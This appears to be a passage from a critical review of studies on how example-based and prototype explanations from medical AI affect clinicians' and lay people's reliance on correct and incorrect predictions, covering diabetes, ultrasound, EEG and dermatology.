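Each participant assessed four women, two of whom the model had classified correctly and two incorrectly. For each woman, participants estimated her risk from 0 to 100%, saw the model's classification with an explanation, and estimated the risk again. One correct and one incorrect classification came with feature contributions, and the other two came with an example.

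The example was a single past patient, shown beside the new one in a table. The software chose the patient most similar to the new one from among those whose outcome matched the prediction. So if the model wrongly predicted high risk, the participant saw a similar woman who had developed gestational diabetes, and never an equally similar woman who had not.

The researchers used the weight of advice to measure how far participants moved towards the advice, counting "high risk" as 100% and "low risk" as 0%. Participants moved towards the advice both when the explanation was an example and when it was feature contributions, with no significant difference between the two (p = 0.775). They ignored the advice entirely in 18% of cases with an example and in 22% with feature contributions.

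Participants did not follow correct advice significantly more than incorrect advice with either explanation. With examples, they moved slightly further towards incorrect advice than towards correct advice, although this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.206). The researchers concluded that both explanations may lead to overreliance.

This is a warning sign, but the evidence is weak. Each participant saw only one correct and one incorrect classification per explanation, so the experiment could have missed an ability to tell them apart. It also had no prediction-only condition. Wrong advice is also harder to identify here than with strep throat. A throat culture can show that a diagnosis was mistaken, but a woman who stays healthy may still have been at high risk, and if she was, a practitioner who raised the estimate acted reasonably.

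Only one participant preferred the example alone, while 12 preferred both explanations, ten preferred feature contributions alone and two preferred neither. One obstetrician wrote, "I don't think comparing to one similar patient is helpful", and asked for a large group of similar patients. Some of the lung cancer oncologists had raised the same objection to being shown only two or three. However, the ten who preferred feature contributions did not take significantly more advice when shown those than when shown examples (p = 0.717), so practitioners' preferences were a poor guide to what influenced their estimates.

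### Prescriptions: a comparison with no explanation

In an experiment by Naiseh and colleagues (2023), the AI's advice was sometimes wrong, and one condition had no explanations. YangLu's *Clinical decision support*, a catalogue entry about the experiment, describes a mock-up of a tool in which medical professionals confirmed or rejected chemotherapy prescriptions. Confirming a wrong prescription could do serious harm. For each one, they saw the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation.

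The researchers compared five ways of presenting a recommendation: with no explanation, with reasons for that particular recommendation, with similar examples, with a change to the case that would have reversed the recommendation, and with a general description of how the model worked. Comparing each explanation with the recommendation alone can show whether it raises trust in correct recommendations and lowers trust in incorrect ones. YangLu notes that simply providing an explanation can create a risk of overreliance.

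However, the experiment measured trust by asking participants about it, and their answers can differ greatly from their behaviour. In the strep throat study, clinicians reported the most trust in the Centor score but agreed with it the least. Counting how often professionals confirmed a wrong prescription would better show how well an explanation protects patients.

Naiseh and colleagues also interviewed some of the participants. According to *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), a paper on explainable AI in healthcare, practitioners wanted to know what data a model had learned from and how recent it was. They worried about the extra workload and asked for more guidance on how to interpret explanations. When the explanation is an example patient, that guidance would have to include how the software chose her. A practitioner who knows that the software chose a past patient only because her outcome matches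 the prediction will not mistake the match for independent confirmation.

### What makes a past case convincing

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, looked at this question outside medicine. They asked 89 people, mostly young and with a background in science or engineering, to judge a system that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system based each prediction on the most similar of 85 recorded drinkers, comparing sex, build, amount drunk, food eaten and time spent drinking. Each participant worked through 12 drinkers. The researchers chose these so that about half of the predictions would be wrong, and did not tell participants which.

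Participants saw the most similar past drinker in one of four formats: alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in words, or next to a counterexample. The counterexample format showed the most similar drinker over the limit and the most similar one under it. After each prediction, participants used a five-point scale to rate whether the explanation gave good information about the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

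How similar the past drinker was to the new one affected how convincing participants found the explanation and how much they trusted the system. Whether the prediction was right affected all three ratings. The results suggest that participants gave lower ratings to dissimilar cases and wrong predictions, though Gates and colleagues do not claim this firmly. If so, participants noticed something was wrong without being told, probably because most adults know roughly what several drinks on an empty stomach will do. A clinician would need comparable knowledge of the disease to notice such problems when the examples are past patients.

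How the system found the case, however, made no measurable difference to participants' ratings. Some participants filled in a form, while others answered questions one at a time and so could follow part of the search. Gates and colleagues take this result as encouraging for systems whose measure of similarity is hard to inspect. It is less encouraging for contestation, because a convincing match may rest on a measure of similarity that the user would reject if she could see it.

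Participants rated the counterexample format lowest, by about 0.25 to 0.4 points where the difference was significant. Gates and colleagues had expected it to do better than the similar case alone. But the system was wrong about half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than chance, so lower trust was appropriate. None of the formats received negative ratings overall, so if anything participants still trusted the system too much. A designer who chose the best-rated format would have dropped the counterexample format, which showed users a reason to doubt the system.

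A past case can make a good argument without being the one most similar to the current patient. Gates and colleagues describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, part of which concerned whether to admit patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, to hospital. For that decision, participants favoured past cases nearer the boundary between admission and discharge over the most similar ones. Such a case can support admission because if a less sick child needed it, this one does too. Counterexamples had little effect overall in that study, but they were useful when participants thought the recommendation was wrong.

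### Evidence or persuasion

On the favourable reading of the strep throat results, the example patients served as evidence. A clinician compared the photograph with throats whose results were known, recognised the pattern, and accepted the prediction for a reason a colleague could check. The high specificity fits this account, since seeing inflamed but strep-negative throats could stop a clinician from calling every red throat strep. However, Gomez and colleagues describe the results beside the examples both as diagnoses and as the AI's earlier predictions. The evidence is weaker if they were predictions, because these only show that the AI is consistent, while a diagnosis confirmed by culture shows something about the disease.

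The unfavourable reading is that a matching case makes any prediction more persuasive, whether or not it is true. Strep throat varies so much in appearance that the researchers could probably have found similar-looking cases to support the wrong answer too. The software in the gestational diabetes experiment routinely found support for wrong predictions, because it searched only among patients whose outcome matched the prediction. Another experiment, on decisions that people with diabetes make about their own care, gives this reading some support. Both examples and rules seemed to persuade participants to follow incorrect advice, and neither led to better decisions than giving no explanation.

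To separate the two readings, researchers would need to compare clinicians who see examples with clinicians who see only the prediction, and report each group's agreement with right and wrong advice separately. Examples that clinicians use as evidence should raise agreement with right advice and lower it with wrong advice, whereas examples that merely persuade should raise both. Four vignettes per person are too few, because an AI that is right 80% of the time would make only about four errors in 20 patients.

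A further test would show clinicians the same prediction with different example patients. One group would see patients similar to their own, a second would see patients picked at random from those with the predicted result, and a third would see a very similar patient with the opposite result. If randomly picked patients raised agreement as much as similar ones, clinicians would be responding to the matching result rather than the resemblance. Asking clinicians to write down their reasons would also show whether those who rejected a wrong prediction had found a relevant difference between the patients or simply distrusted the algorithm.

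## Fetal ultrasound and EEG: prototype networks tested with clinicians

No clinician in the strep throat experiment saw the AI's prediction by itself, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the example patients. Nicolson and colleagues did include a prediction-only stage in their study, in which ten clinicians estimated gestational age from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Also seeing the model's prototypes, the past images behind each prediction, reduced it to 14.3, but this further change could easily be due to chance.

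### How a prototype network computes its output

The gestational age model is an adaptation of ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet and tested it on photographs of birds. Each of its prototypes represents part of a training image, such as the head of a sparrow. The network classifies a new image in four steps:

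1. *Turning patches into embeddings.* A standard image-recognition network converts the image into a grid, which has 7 × 7 cells in the bird model. Each cell holds an embedding of one patch of the image.
2. *Measuring distances.* A prototype is an embedding of the same length, so the network can compute the distance between each prototype and every patch.
3. *Converting distances into similarity scores.* A short distance gives a high score. For each prototype, the network keeps only the score of the best-matching patch.
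4. *Adding up the scores.* The network multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results to get a total for each class, and converts the totals into probabilities.

The formula for the third step is

similarity = log( (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε) )

*d* is the distance between the prototype and the closest patch, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the two are identical. The score falls towards zero as the distance grows. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of another clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

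Suppose a much simplified model classifies a fetus as 28–30 or 30–32 weeks old. It has two prototypes for each age range, and ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | Age range | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28–30 weeks | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| B | 28–30 weeks | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| C | 30–32 weeks | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| D | 30–32 weeks | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class, and adjust the weights later. With the starting weights, the totals are

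28–30 weeks: (3.04 + 0.69) − 0.5 × (1.79 + 1.10) = 2.29

30–32 weeks: (1.79 + 1.10) − 0.5 × (3.04 + 0.69) = 1.02

These totals correspond to a 78% probability that the fetus is 28–30 weeks old. If a sonographer pointed out that the patch matching prototype A was only a shadow on the scan, and the network left that score out, the totals would become −0.75 and 2.54. The model would then give a 96% probability to 30–32 weeks. Removing a single match can therefore reverse the output, but the clinicians in the gestational age study could only look at the matches and could not remove any.

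Training adjusts the embeddings and the prototypes together, to bring at least one patch of each training image close to a prototype of its own class and keep the image's patches far from the prototypes of other classes. At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers. To give it a picture, Chen and colleagues replace it with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how the grid of matches is enlarged to the size of the image to make a heat map showing where the prototype fits best.

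Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) classify prototype-based models as having built-in explanations in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 200 papers. The scores ProtoPNet shows are the ones it adds up to classify an image, but its embeddings still come from an ordinary deep network. A clinician therefore cannot see whether brightness, the curve of the bone or something else made a patch of skull match a prototype.

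### Adapting the network to gestational age

ProtoPNet chooses between classes, so to estimate age, Nicolson and colleagues divided the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges of about two weeks, with wider ranges at both ends. The model outputs one of these ranges, such as 18–20 weeks.

Nicolson and colleagues also dropped the rule that each prototype supports only one class, because fetuses of similar ages share many features. The model had 65 prototypes, too many to show to a clinician, so they removed the weak connections between prototypes and age ranges and trained the model further. Four prototypes then accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning, compared with 42% without pruning. A display of four prototypes still left out about a fifth of the basis for a typical estimate.

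### Three stages with ten clinicians

The participants were nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, seven of whom had at least six years' experience of fetal ultrasound. In each of three stages, they estimated gestational age from 65 images of the fetal head and rated their confidence in each estimate. In the first stage they worked without AI and marked the features they had used. At least 24 hours later, they repeated the estimates with the model's prediction beside each image. After at least another 24 hours, they repeated them with both the prediction and its explanation, which paired regions of the scan with similar regions of training images. Written instructions and videos explained how to interpret these pairs, using the phrase "this looks like that", but did not tell participants how to use them when estimating age.

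| Measure | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction produced a large improvement (p = 0.008) and raised confidence. Adding the prototypes did not significantly change the error (p = 0.6), the weight of advice (p = 0.58) or appropriate reliance (p = 0.3), but it raised confidence again by a tiny, statistically significant amount (p = 0.014).

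The model's own average error was 9.4 days. Even with every form of help, participants' average error was still about five days higher. In the third stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as overreliance. An explanation could therefore reduce the average error simply by persuading people to follow the model more often, even if it did not help them recognise which estimates were wrong.

The prototypes don't seem to have persuaded participants to trust the model either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 after the third stage, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was significant. Participants' average comfort with using machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice also fell, from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it (p = 0.046), even though the predictions had cut their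 errors by a third.

### Different responses to the same explanation

The average change between the second and third stages was small, but participants differed widely. Six made smaller errors once they had the prototypes and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6 days.

One participant's estimates were within the model's range 49% of the time with predictions alone and 98% with prototypes, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second participant stopped revealing the model's predictions and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so the prototypes could hardly have made them rely on it more.

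Nicolson and colleagues tested whether participants' characteristics predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Age, clinical experience, and earlier opinions and experience of AI did not, but with ten participants the analysis could have detected only a very strong relationship. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve more (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). They seem to have had some sense of the effect on their own work, unlike the practitioners in the gestational diabetes study. But the participant whose error rose most wrote only that it was "interesting" to see how the AI had reached its estimates.

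### Prototypes and the way sonographers read a scan

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the prototypes did not fit the way some participants judged age. Sonographers usually take a measurement, such as head circumference, and compare it with a growth chart. To use the prototypes, they had to judge whether two patches looked alike. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. The participants also differed from one another. In the first stage they averaged about three features per image, and each person used about eight different features over the whole set, so a prototype that made sense to one participant might have meant little to another.

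One participant found the display "very confusing" because the highlighted box sometimes covered the occiput (the back of the skull) and sometimes the frontal bone, while the new scan was in a different position. ProtoPNet allows this because it keeps the best match for each prototype wherever it occurs in the image. Another participant could not understand why some explanations related to completely different gestational ages. This may have happened because Nicolson and colleagues allowed a prototype to count towards several age ranges.

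Both participants had noticed something real about the explanations, but neither comment shows that an estimate was wrong. Bone texture might indicate age wherever the bone is. The participant who objected to the boxes acknowledged this and said the algorithm might be able to analyse areas that the naked eye could not. If so, a sonographer has no good way to check the match, so the match is not a good reason to accept or reject the estimate.

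Nicolson and colleagues propose explanations that follow clinicians' reasoning more closely, for example by referring to diagnostic guidelines, and training in how to use them. They prefer this to tailoring explanations to each user, since a format that most clinicians interpret the same way would have more predictable effects. They also suggest that unfamiliar explanations may have increased participants' mental effort, but did not measure this.

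### Practice, chance and an unfamiliar task

All participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the 1.4-day improvement between the second and third stages. Fatigue or boredom could equally have hidden a larger benefit. Practice is less likely to explain the 7.8-day improvement between the first and second stages, because the participants' estimates also moved much closer to the model's.

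The fixed order also makes the individual differences harder to interpret. Nobody repeated the prediction-only stage, so it is unclear how much each person's error would have changed without the prototypes. Some of the spread may be ordinary variation, and participants with large errors in the second stage had more room to improve. The clearest evidence of harm comes from the participant who stopped looking at the predictions and whose comment linked this to the explanations.

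Ten participants are too few to rule out a useful average benefit. Nicolson and colleagues calculated p = 0.6 as though different people had completed the second and third stages, but the same people completed both. Comparing each person's two errors, which the paper also reports, gives a p-value of about 0.35. The 95% confidence interval for the average change in error runs from a reduction of about 4.5 days to an increase of about 1.7 days, so the prototypes may have helped noticeably, had no effect or done slight harm.

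The task was also unusual because the participants knew fetal ultrasound well but had no training in estimating age by eye. Nicolson and colleagues point out that no experts in this task exist. People without an established method may defer to a model more readily than they would in their normal work, and may find it harder to explain what is wrong with a prototype. Prototypes could be more useful in a field where clinicians already classify what they see by its shape.

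### EEG patterns and a gain of 24 points

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care staff use it to look for seizures and for seizure-like patterns that can also harm the brain. These patterns are hard to tell apart, and even trained raters often disagree. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype network that sorts recordings into seizures, four kinds of seizure-like pattern and "other". Clinicians classified 71% of recordings correctly with the network and 47% without it.

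The network, ProtoPMed-EEG, was trained on recordings of intensive care patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. It compares each whole 50-second recording with prototypes that are also whole recordings, and measures similarity by the angle between their embeddings. It has 45 prototypes, according to the study's 2022 preprint by Barnett, Guo and colleagues, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. Thirty each represent a single category, and the other 15 each represent a mixture of two, because many recordings fall between categories.

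Each prototype adds its similarity multiplied by its weight to the score for a category. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, the most similar prototype contributes 0.911 × 0.430 = 0.392, while the third most similar contributes 0.760 × 0.548 = 0.417 because its weight is larger. A clinician would therefore be wrong to assume that the most similar recording affected the prediction most.

Eight people completed the reader study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an expert in EEG. After basic training, they classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. Barnett and colleagues randomly assigned them to use the AI in the first or second round. All eight did better with AI, by 11 to 39 percentage points according to the preprint. They correctly identified 65% of seizures with AI and 45% without it.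 They also took longer with AI, at about 32 seconds per recording compared with 25.

Varying the order of the rounds makes practice a less likely explanation than in the gestational age study. In the preprint's individual results, the three people who used the AI first averaged 49% when they later worked without it, while the five who started without it averaged 46%. Having already seen the recordings with prototypes and predictions apparently made little difference. All seven who answered a survey felt that they had become better at identifying the patterns after the round with AI. The comparison gives little support to that impression, but it is too small to settle whether the system taught them anything.

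### Why the prototypes cannot take the credit

The reader study had no prediction-only condition. In the round with AI, the screen showed the new recording, one comparable prototype and a bar chart of the model's predictions for the six categories. In the other round, participants saw neither the prototype nor the chart. The 24-point gain therefore measures the effect of the whole system, and the bar chart alone might have produced most or all of it.

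In the gestational age study, a comparison of this kind would have shown error falling by 9.2 days with the prototype network, although the prediction alone accounted for 7.8 of those days.

The EEG participants' comments do not settle the question. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", which the bar chart supplied. Another thought the AI was weakest at finding comparable recordings, and a third wanted more varied prototypes. Others called the system helpful without mentioning a specific part.

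In *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, a Duke University article, Kingery (2024) writes that the participants also outperformed people who had used a similar "black box" algorithm in a previous study. Even if they did, the reason may be that they were more skilled or that their algorithm was more accurate.

Barnett and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the recordings that the model got wrong, so the gain could also come from participants deferring to a model that was usually right. Deference could also explain why participants agreed with each other more often with the AI (62%) than without it (47%).

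The choice of recordings also limits the study. Barnett and colleagues selected recordings on which experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each category. This gave the test reliable correct answers but removed many of the ambiguous recordings, for which a prototype might be more useful than a label alone. For example, if a recording matches a prototype halfway between a seizure and a less dangerous pattern, a doctor might treat the patient more aggressively. Barnett and colleagues suggest this use, but their participants only categorized the recordings and made no treatment decisions.

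Barnett and colleagues say the network's explanations have "perfect fidelity" to its decision-making, but acknowledge that they cover only the final steps. A clinician therefore has to infer how much the height of the waves or the distance between their peaks counted towards the similarity. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, addresses part of this problem. It presents a model that detects the brief discharges characteristic of epilepsy by comparing a recording with similar ones from its training data. The model displays how similar the discharges are in shape and in location on the scalp, so a neurologist could accept that two discharges have the same shape but object that they come from different parts of the brain.

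## Skin disease: similar images chosen to match the prediction

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested similar images of skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Unlike the EEG study, it also tested the prediction alone and reported accuracy separately for wrong predictions. When lay people saw similar images beside a prediction about a mole, their accuracy rose by 10.9 percentage points if the prediction was right and fell by 17.0 points if it was wrong. Both effects were slightly larger than those of the prediction alone, although the differences could be due to chance. The software showed only images with the predicted diagnosis.

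*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the detailed figures below come from the December 2025 preprint. The lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, covered the published version in an article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The article repeats the preprint's main figures for language-model explanations but gives none for similar images.

### Two tasks and four kinds of support

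After a short tutorial, the lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant, which is close to the model's accuracy in ordinary testing.

The physicians had the harder task of typing three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with the most likely first. Ten of the photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The other two came from a pool of 30 common conditions. On average, the AI was correct on 9.5 of the 12, or 79.2%. The choice of photographs raised this figure a lot, because in ordinary testing the model's average accuracy across the four main conditions was only 48%.

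Participants saw the AI's output in one of four forms:

- *Prediction only.* The display gave the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it.
- *Heat map.* Colours on the photograph marked the regions that contributed most to the prediction.
- *Similar images.* Three past photographs appeared beside the new one.
- *Language-model text.* GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, received the photograph and the prediction and wrote a short list of reasons for that prediction.

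Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which paired each of these four forms with each of two orders of judgement. Some participants gave their own answer first and then revised it with the AI's help, while others saw the AI's output from the start.

### Why the similar images could not disagree

The software found similar images by comparing the embedding of the new photograph with those of the model's training images. It then showed three images with the predicted diagnosis, two from patients in the new patient's skin-tone group (light or dark) and one from the other group.

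In one example from the preprint, the model mistook an atypical but benign mole for a melanoma. A participant in the similar-images group would have seen three melanomas beside it. If the model had classified the mole correctly, they would have seen three benign moles instead. Because the diagnoses of the similar images match the prediction, they cannot show whether it is right.

A search without this restriction could have warned users that the prediction might be wrong. Suppose each image retrieved for a true melanoma has an 80% chance of showing a melanoma, and each image retrieved for a nevus that the model has mistaken for melanoma has a 40% chance. If the three retrieved images are independent, the chances of different panels are as follows.

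| Panel | Lesion is a melanoma | Lesion is a nevus that the model calls a melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted search: three melanomas | 51% | 6% |
| Unrestricted search: two or three nevi | 10% | 65% |
| Search restricted to the predicted diagnosis: three melanomas | 100% | 100% |

With the unrestricted search, three melanomas would be good evidence for the prediction, because they are eight times as likely when it is right as when it is wrong. Two or three nevi would be a good reason to doubt it. The restricted search produces three melanomas whether the prediction is right or wrong, so their diagnoses give the participant no information beyond the prediction itself. The gestational diabetes experiment had the same problem.

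Participants could still judge whether the three images looked like the new one, and a poor resemblance might be a reason for doubt. But a resemblance is hard to judge without seeing how closely the nearest nevi match the lesion. If three melanomas look fairly similar to it and three nevi look almost identical, participants would notice the problem only if they saw both sets. The rule about skin tone also makes the judgment harder, because one of the three images may look different only because it shows a patient from the other group.

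A close resemblance also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right. Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative the explanations were, and they gave high ratings to the similar images for at least one wrong prediction shown in the preprint. The training images included 8,686 melanomas and 24,746 nevi, so the software had many similar images to choose from for either diagnosis.

### Earlier studies of image retrieval

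Some systems can retrieve images with differing diagnoses. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* describes one that retrieves six images and predicts the most common diagnosis among them. A four-to-two split can give a clinician more reason to doubt the prediction than six matching diagnoses. Nine readers classified 62.2% of skin lesions correctly without the system and 84.9% with the retrieved images. The system's diagnosis was right 89% of the time, so the average reader would have done better by always adopting it. However, the two readers who were most accurate without the system outperformed its diagnosis once they had the images. They may have recognised some cases in which the system was wrong, but two readers are too few to establish this.

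Tschandl and colleagues had compared image retrieval with other forms of AI support on a larger scale in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. One alternative was class probabilities, a list of the model's probabilities for every possible diagnosis. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, the study had 302 raters from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, and class probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77%. A single prediction of whether the lesion was malignant did not improve it. Tschandl and colleagues found that class probabilities also worked better than image retrieval. This may be because the probabilities show how strong the alternatives are. If the model gives 55% to melanoma and 40% to nevus, a clinician knows at once which other diagnosis to consider, whereas with similar images she has to work this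 out by eye.

### Lay people gained more and lost more

Across all four forms of support, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. They would have reached 83.3% by accepting every prediction. Almost all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance, so the AI mainly prevented false alarms and did little to help people find cancers.

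The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each form of support. The physicians' accuracy is based only on the diagnosis they put first.

| Support | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Physicians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
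| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

For lay people, the types of support that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice must have moved to the AI's answer. Compared with the prediction alone, similar images increased movement towards the AI's answer by 2.3 points when it was right and by 2.4 points when it was wrong. The increases would be expected to be similar if the images merely made every prediction more persuasive.

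The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four forms of support, and accuracy with similar images did not differ significantly from accuracy with the prediction alone, whether the AI was right or wrong. Only language-model text differed significantly from the prediction alone, in that it widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice (p = 0.035). GPT-4V was told the prediction and had to justify it, so its text was as one-sided as the similar images.

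Lay people also showed no sign of distinguishing good panels from poor ones. When the AI was right, similar images that the dermatologists had rated poorly raised accuracy by about 4 points more than those they had rated highly, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Participants who had learned about melanoma minutes earlier may not have known which resemblances mattered.

### How accurate the AI has to be

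Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that wrong predictions hurt lay people's performance more than right ones helped it. Similar images still improved accuracy overall, because each participant saw five times as many right predictions as wrong ones:

average change = (10 × 10.9 − 2 × 17.0) / 12 = 6.25 points

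This agrees with the reported gain of 6.3 points. If *a* is the share of predictions that are right, and the two effects stay the same, the general formula is

average change = *a* × 10.9 − (1 − *a*) × 17.0

The result is zero when *a* = 17.0 / (10.9 + 17.0), or about 61%. An AI that was right 70% of the time would improve accuracy by about 2.5 points, while one that was right half the time would reduce it by about 3. The same calculation for the prediction alone gives a threshold of about 63%, so adding similar images makes little difference to how accurate an AI needs to be to improve accuracy.

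The effects might differ with a less accurate AI. People who noticed frequent mistakes might stop following it, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm. A weaker model would also make mistakes on easier photographs. More people would get these right on their own, so the AI could mislead more of them, but they might also be more confident in their answers and keep them.

The threshold suggests that lay people could, to some extent, tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. If they had adopted the same share of both, the threshold would have equaled their unaided accuracy of 69.7%, but it was lower. If their unaided accuracy was about 70% both on photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong, they corrected about 36% of their mistakes after right predictions and abandoned about 24% of their correct answers after wrong ones. The real difference is probably smaller,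 because photographs that misled the AI may have been harder for people too. The result was similar when people saw the prediction alone, so their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones can't have come mainly from the images.

### Physicians and the claim of resilience

The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and in about 33% with it. The prediction alone brought the largest gain, 25.8 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for similar images, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). When Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any of the three diagnoses was right, the gains were nearly equal, at 45.0 and 43.8 points.

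Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever form of support they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. They suggest that a lay person uses an explanation to form a belief, while a physician checks it against a diagnosis she already has in mind. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record participants' reasons. The physicians' low starting accuracy also makes the lack of change much less informative than it seems.

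Wrong advice can reduce accuracy only in cases the physician would otherwise have got right. Unaided, physicians were right in 11.5% of cases, so if wrong predictions had led them to abandon 24% of their correct answers, as in the lay group, accuracy would have fallen by only about 2.8 points. The experiment was too small to detect such a change. With 153 physicians in eight groups, only about 19 would have judged for themselves before seeing similar images. Together they would have faced about 48 wrong predictions and would have been right about five or six of those cases unaided, so losing a quarter of these correct answers would have meant one or two mistakes.

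Accuracy also doesn't capture deference by physicians who were already wrong. If a physician diagnoses psoriasis in a patient who has Lyme disease and then adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis of eczema, she is wrong both times and her accuracy doesn't change. To measure resilience, researchers would need to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis. The lay task did not have this problem, since a person with only two options can't switch from one wrong answer to another.

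The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. Their accuracy with AI was about 33%, far below the 79.2% they would have reached by always putting its prediction first. If wrong predictions had no effect, the whole gain came from the correct ones, and physicians still put another diagnosis first in about six out of ten cases where the AI was right. Some were more open to the AI's suggestion than this implies, because the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in their three answers about 60% of the time. Even so, people who give little weight to any advice will resist wrong advice too, whether or not they recognise it as wrong.

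The 320 medical students who did the same task provide better evidence for the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also classified participants as "deferential" if, with AI, they answered correctly only in cases where the AI was right. Deferential participants were more common among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and among people who knew less about skin disease (p = 0.005). In the preprint, deference does not decline steadily with years of practice, although Columbia DBMI writes that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

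The classification is a poor measure of deference in such a difficult task. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right each time would get two cases in a row wrong about 78% of the time. If the AI was also wrong in those two cases, and she independently reached its correct answer in any other, she would count as deferential. This problem also affects the study's finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice (among lay people, 65.8% compared with 72.5%). Less skilled people are more likely to make the same mistakes as the AI on their own, so the classification would produce some of this difference even if nobody deferred.

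Explanations did significantly affect how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. With language-model text, more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate (r = 0.49), whereas without AI there was almost no relationship (r = 0.08). Xu and colleagues analysed the other three forms of support together, so it is unclear whether similar images had this effect.

### Judging before or after the AI

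In the groups that saw the AI's output from the start, participants answered once with the output on the screen and again after the software hid it. Participants in the other groups answered first on their own and then with the AI's output. By the second answer, everyone had received the same information.

The order made almost no difference to the accuracy of that second answer. The two orders differed by half a point among lay people (p = 0.65) and by two points among physicians (p = 0.57). In most comparisons, participants who saw the AI first deferred more often. Among lay people, deference increased with every form of support, including similar images, but the average increase of 8.4 points was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with language-model text, but order had no significant effect on their deference in the preprint's supplementary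 analysis.

Xu and colleagues overstate these results when they call them "clear evidence" for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Most are not significant, and they depend on the questionable measure of deference. Still, asking people to judge first did not reduce their final accuracy. It also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before the AI could influence her. If she later contests the output, a colleague can use that record to see whether she had an independent diagnosis or simply distrusted the software.

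### Showing similar cases after a disagreement

Xu and colleagues suggest favouring explanations that are less narrative, such as similar images, for lay users because they expect these to encourage active comparison. Their results do little to support this. When the AI was wrong, similar images were somewhat less harmful than language-model text but somewhat more harmful than the prediction alone, and neither difference was significant. Among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly, text and similar images were about equally harmful (p = 0.85).

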